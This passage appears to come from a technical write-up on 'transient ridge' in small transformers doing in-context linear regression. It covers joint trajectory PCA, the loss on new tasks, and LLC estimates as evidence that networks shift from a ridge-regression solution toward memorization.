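If one task has a total squared error of 0.1 and another has 1.1, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. Carroll and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE. It is the best possible method for sequences from the *M* training tasks, but it does badly on new tasks. As *M* grows, its predictions approach those of ridge regression.

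The networks had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, started from the same initial parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps. For intermediate values of *M*, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it toward the memorizing solution. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern transient ridge.

### One set of axes for all the networks

To follow this change, Carroll and colleagues used joint trajectory PCA. Ordinary essential dynamics finds separate components for each run, so a turn in one plot can't be compared directly with a turn in another. The joint version has four steps:

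1. Choose 512 sequences from a task that every finite set contains, and record a network's 16 predictions on each. This gives 8,192 numbers per checkpoint.
2. Do this for all 2,203 checkpoints of all 24 networks, and stack the results in a single table.
3. Centre the table and apply PCA, so that every network's path has the same axes.
4. Calculate where ridge regression and the memorizing predictors would lie on these axes. They play no part in finding the components.

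The first component mostly followed the loss on the shared task. The second corresponded closely to the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing solution, although the procedure used no information about either. With few tasks, the paths went straight to the memorizing solution. With more tasks, they bent increasingly towards ridge regression before turning away. With even more tasks, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

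The plot shows the first two components, which explain only 27.5% of the variance. The curves also changed noticeably when Carroll and colleagues used only evenly spaced checkpoints. They accept that PCA can create turning points in any slowly changing series, and say they treat these as meaningful only because the turning points match a separate measurement.

That measurement is the loss on new tasks. Ridge regression handles new tasks well and the memorizing solution doesn't, so a network that moves from one to the other should get better on new tasks and then worse. For *M* between 16 and 128, this is what happened:

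| Number of tasks *M* | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge regression |

The turns in the second component coincided with these low points. However, a low point indicates a change of method only if the loss clearly rises afterwards, since every curve has a lowest point somewhere. The network in the last row had one at step 28,300, although it ended up at ridge regression.

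This evidence answers much of the objection about many metrics. Panwar and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that the loss on new tasks falls and then rises, so it was an obvious test to apply. The low point also moved from step 2,570 to step 14,700 as *M* grew from 16 to 128, and the turn in the path moved with it. All the networks had the same number of steps and the same checkpoints, so it is unclear why an artefact of PCA alone would shift in this way.

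### Where the LLC comes in

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free-energy formula, which can favour a simpler solution at first and a more accurate one later. If the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and an LLC 20 higher, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples. With more tasks, there is more to memorize, and memorizing reduces the loss by less. If the gap in loss shrinks to 0.005 and the gap in LLC grows to 30, the switch comes at about 67,000 examples, which matches the later departures at larger *M*. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the formula predicts no detour.

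Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. It rose with *M* at first and passed the value for ridge regression at about the *M* where the detours began, as it should if the explanation is right. But it stopped rising once *M* passed 32, which they didn't expect. The formula also predicts that every network with a finite *M* will eventually move away from ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of doing so. They may have needed more training or more capacity, or the analogy with Bayesian inference may not hold.

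The LLC was less helpful for dating the change. When Carroll and colleagues tracked it during training, it spiked near the low point in the loss on new tasks for some of the smaller intermediate values of *M*, but the spike was weaker or absent for larger ones. In those runs, the departure from ridge regression happened around the time the LLC fell across all the networks, which may have hidden the spike. A plateau rule could therefore miss a change that is clear in both the output path and the loss on new tasks.

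### From a bend to a change of algorithm

For *M* between 16 and 128, the bend seems to mark an identified change in how the network behaves. Carroll and colleagues could write down the two methods in advance and measure how far the network's predictions were from each. They also had a separate test on which the two methods give different results, and they could move the change by altering the training data.

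Carroll and colleagues didn't show how the networks compute these predictions. The path and the distances come from sequences whose task was in the training data, and they say that the networks may not follow either method faithfully on all inputs. Two networks could make similar predictions through different internal mechanisms, so the evidence so far supports "change of algorithm" only as a description of behaviour.

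The result also doesn't apply to the forms in the earlier regression run. Every sequence in that run had a new task, so the network had no fixed set of tasks to memorize and this change couldn't occur. Hoogland and colleagues list the training step of each of the four forms but leave the column for its content blank. Without a candidate for what the network was approaching, there is no prediction to test on other inputs. The one network that Carroll and colleagues trained with a new task for every sequence offers some support for the main stages. It had about 50 times as many parameters as the earlier network, and its LLC also rose with a brief early pause and fell later in training. Carroll and colleagues don't report whether it had the extra near-plateaus.
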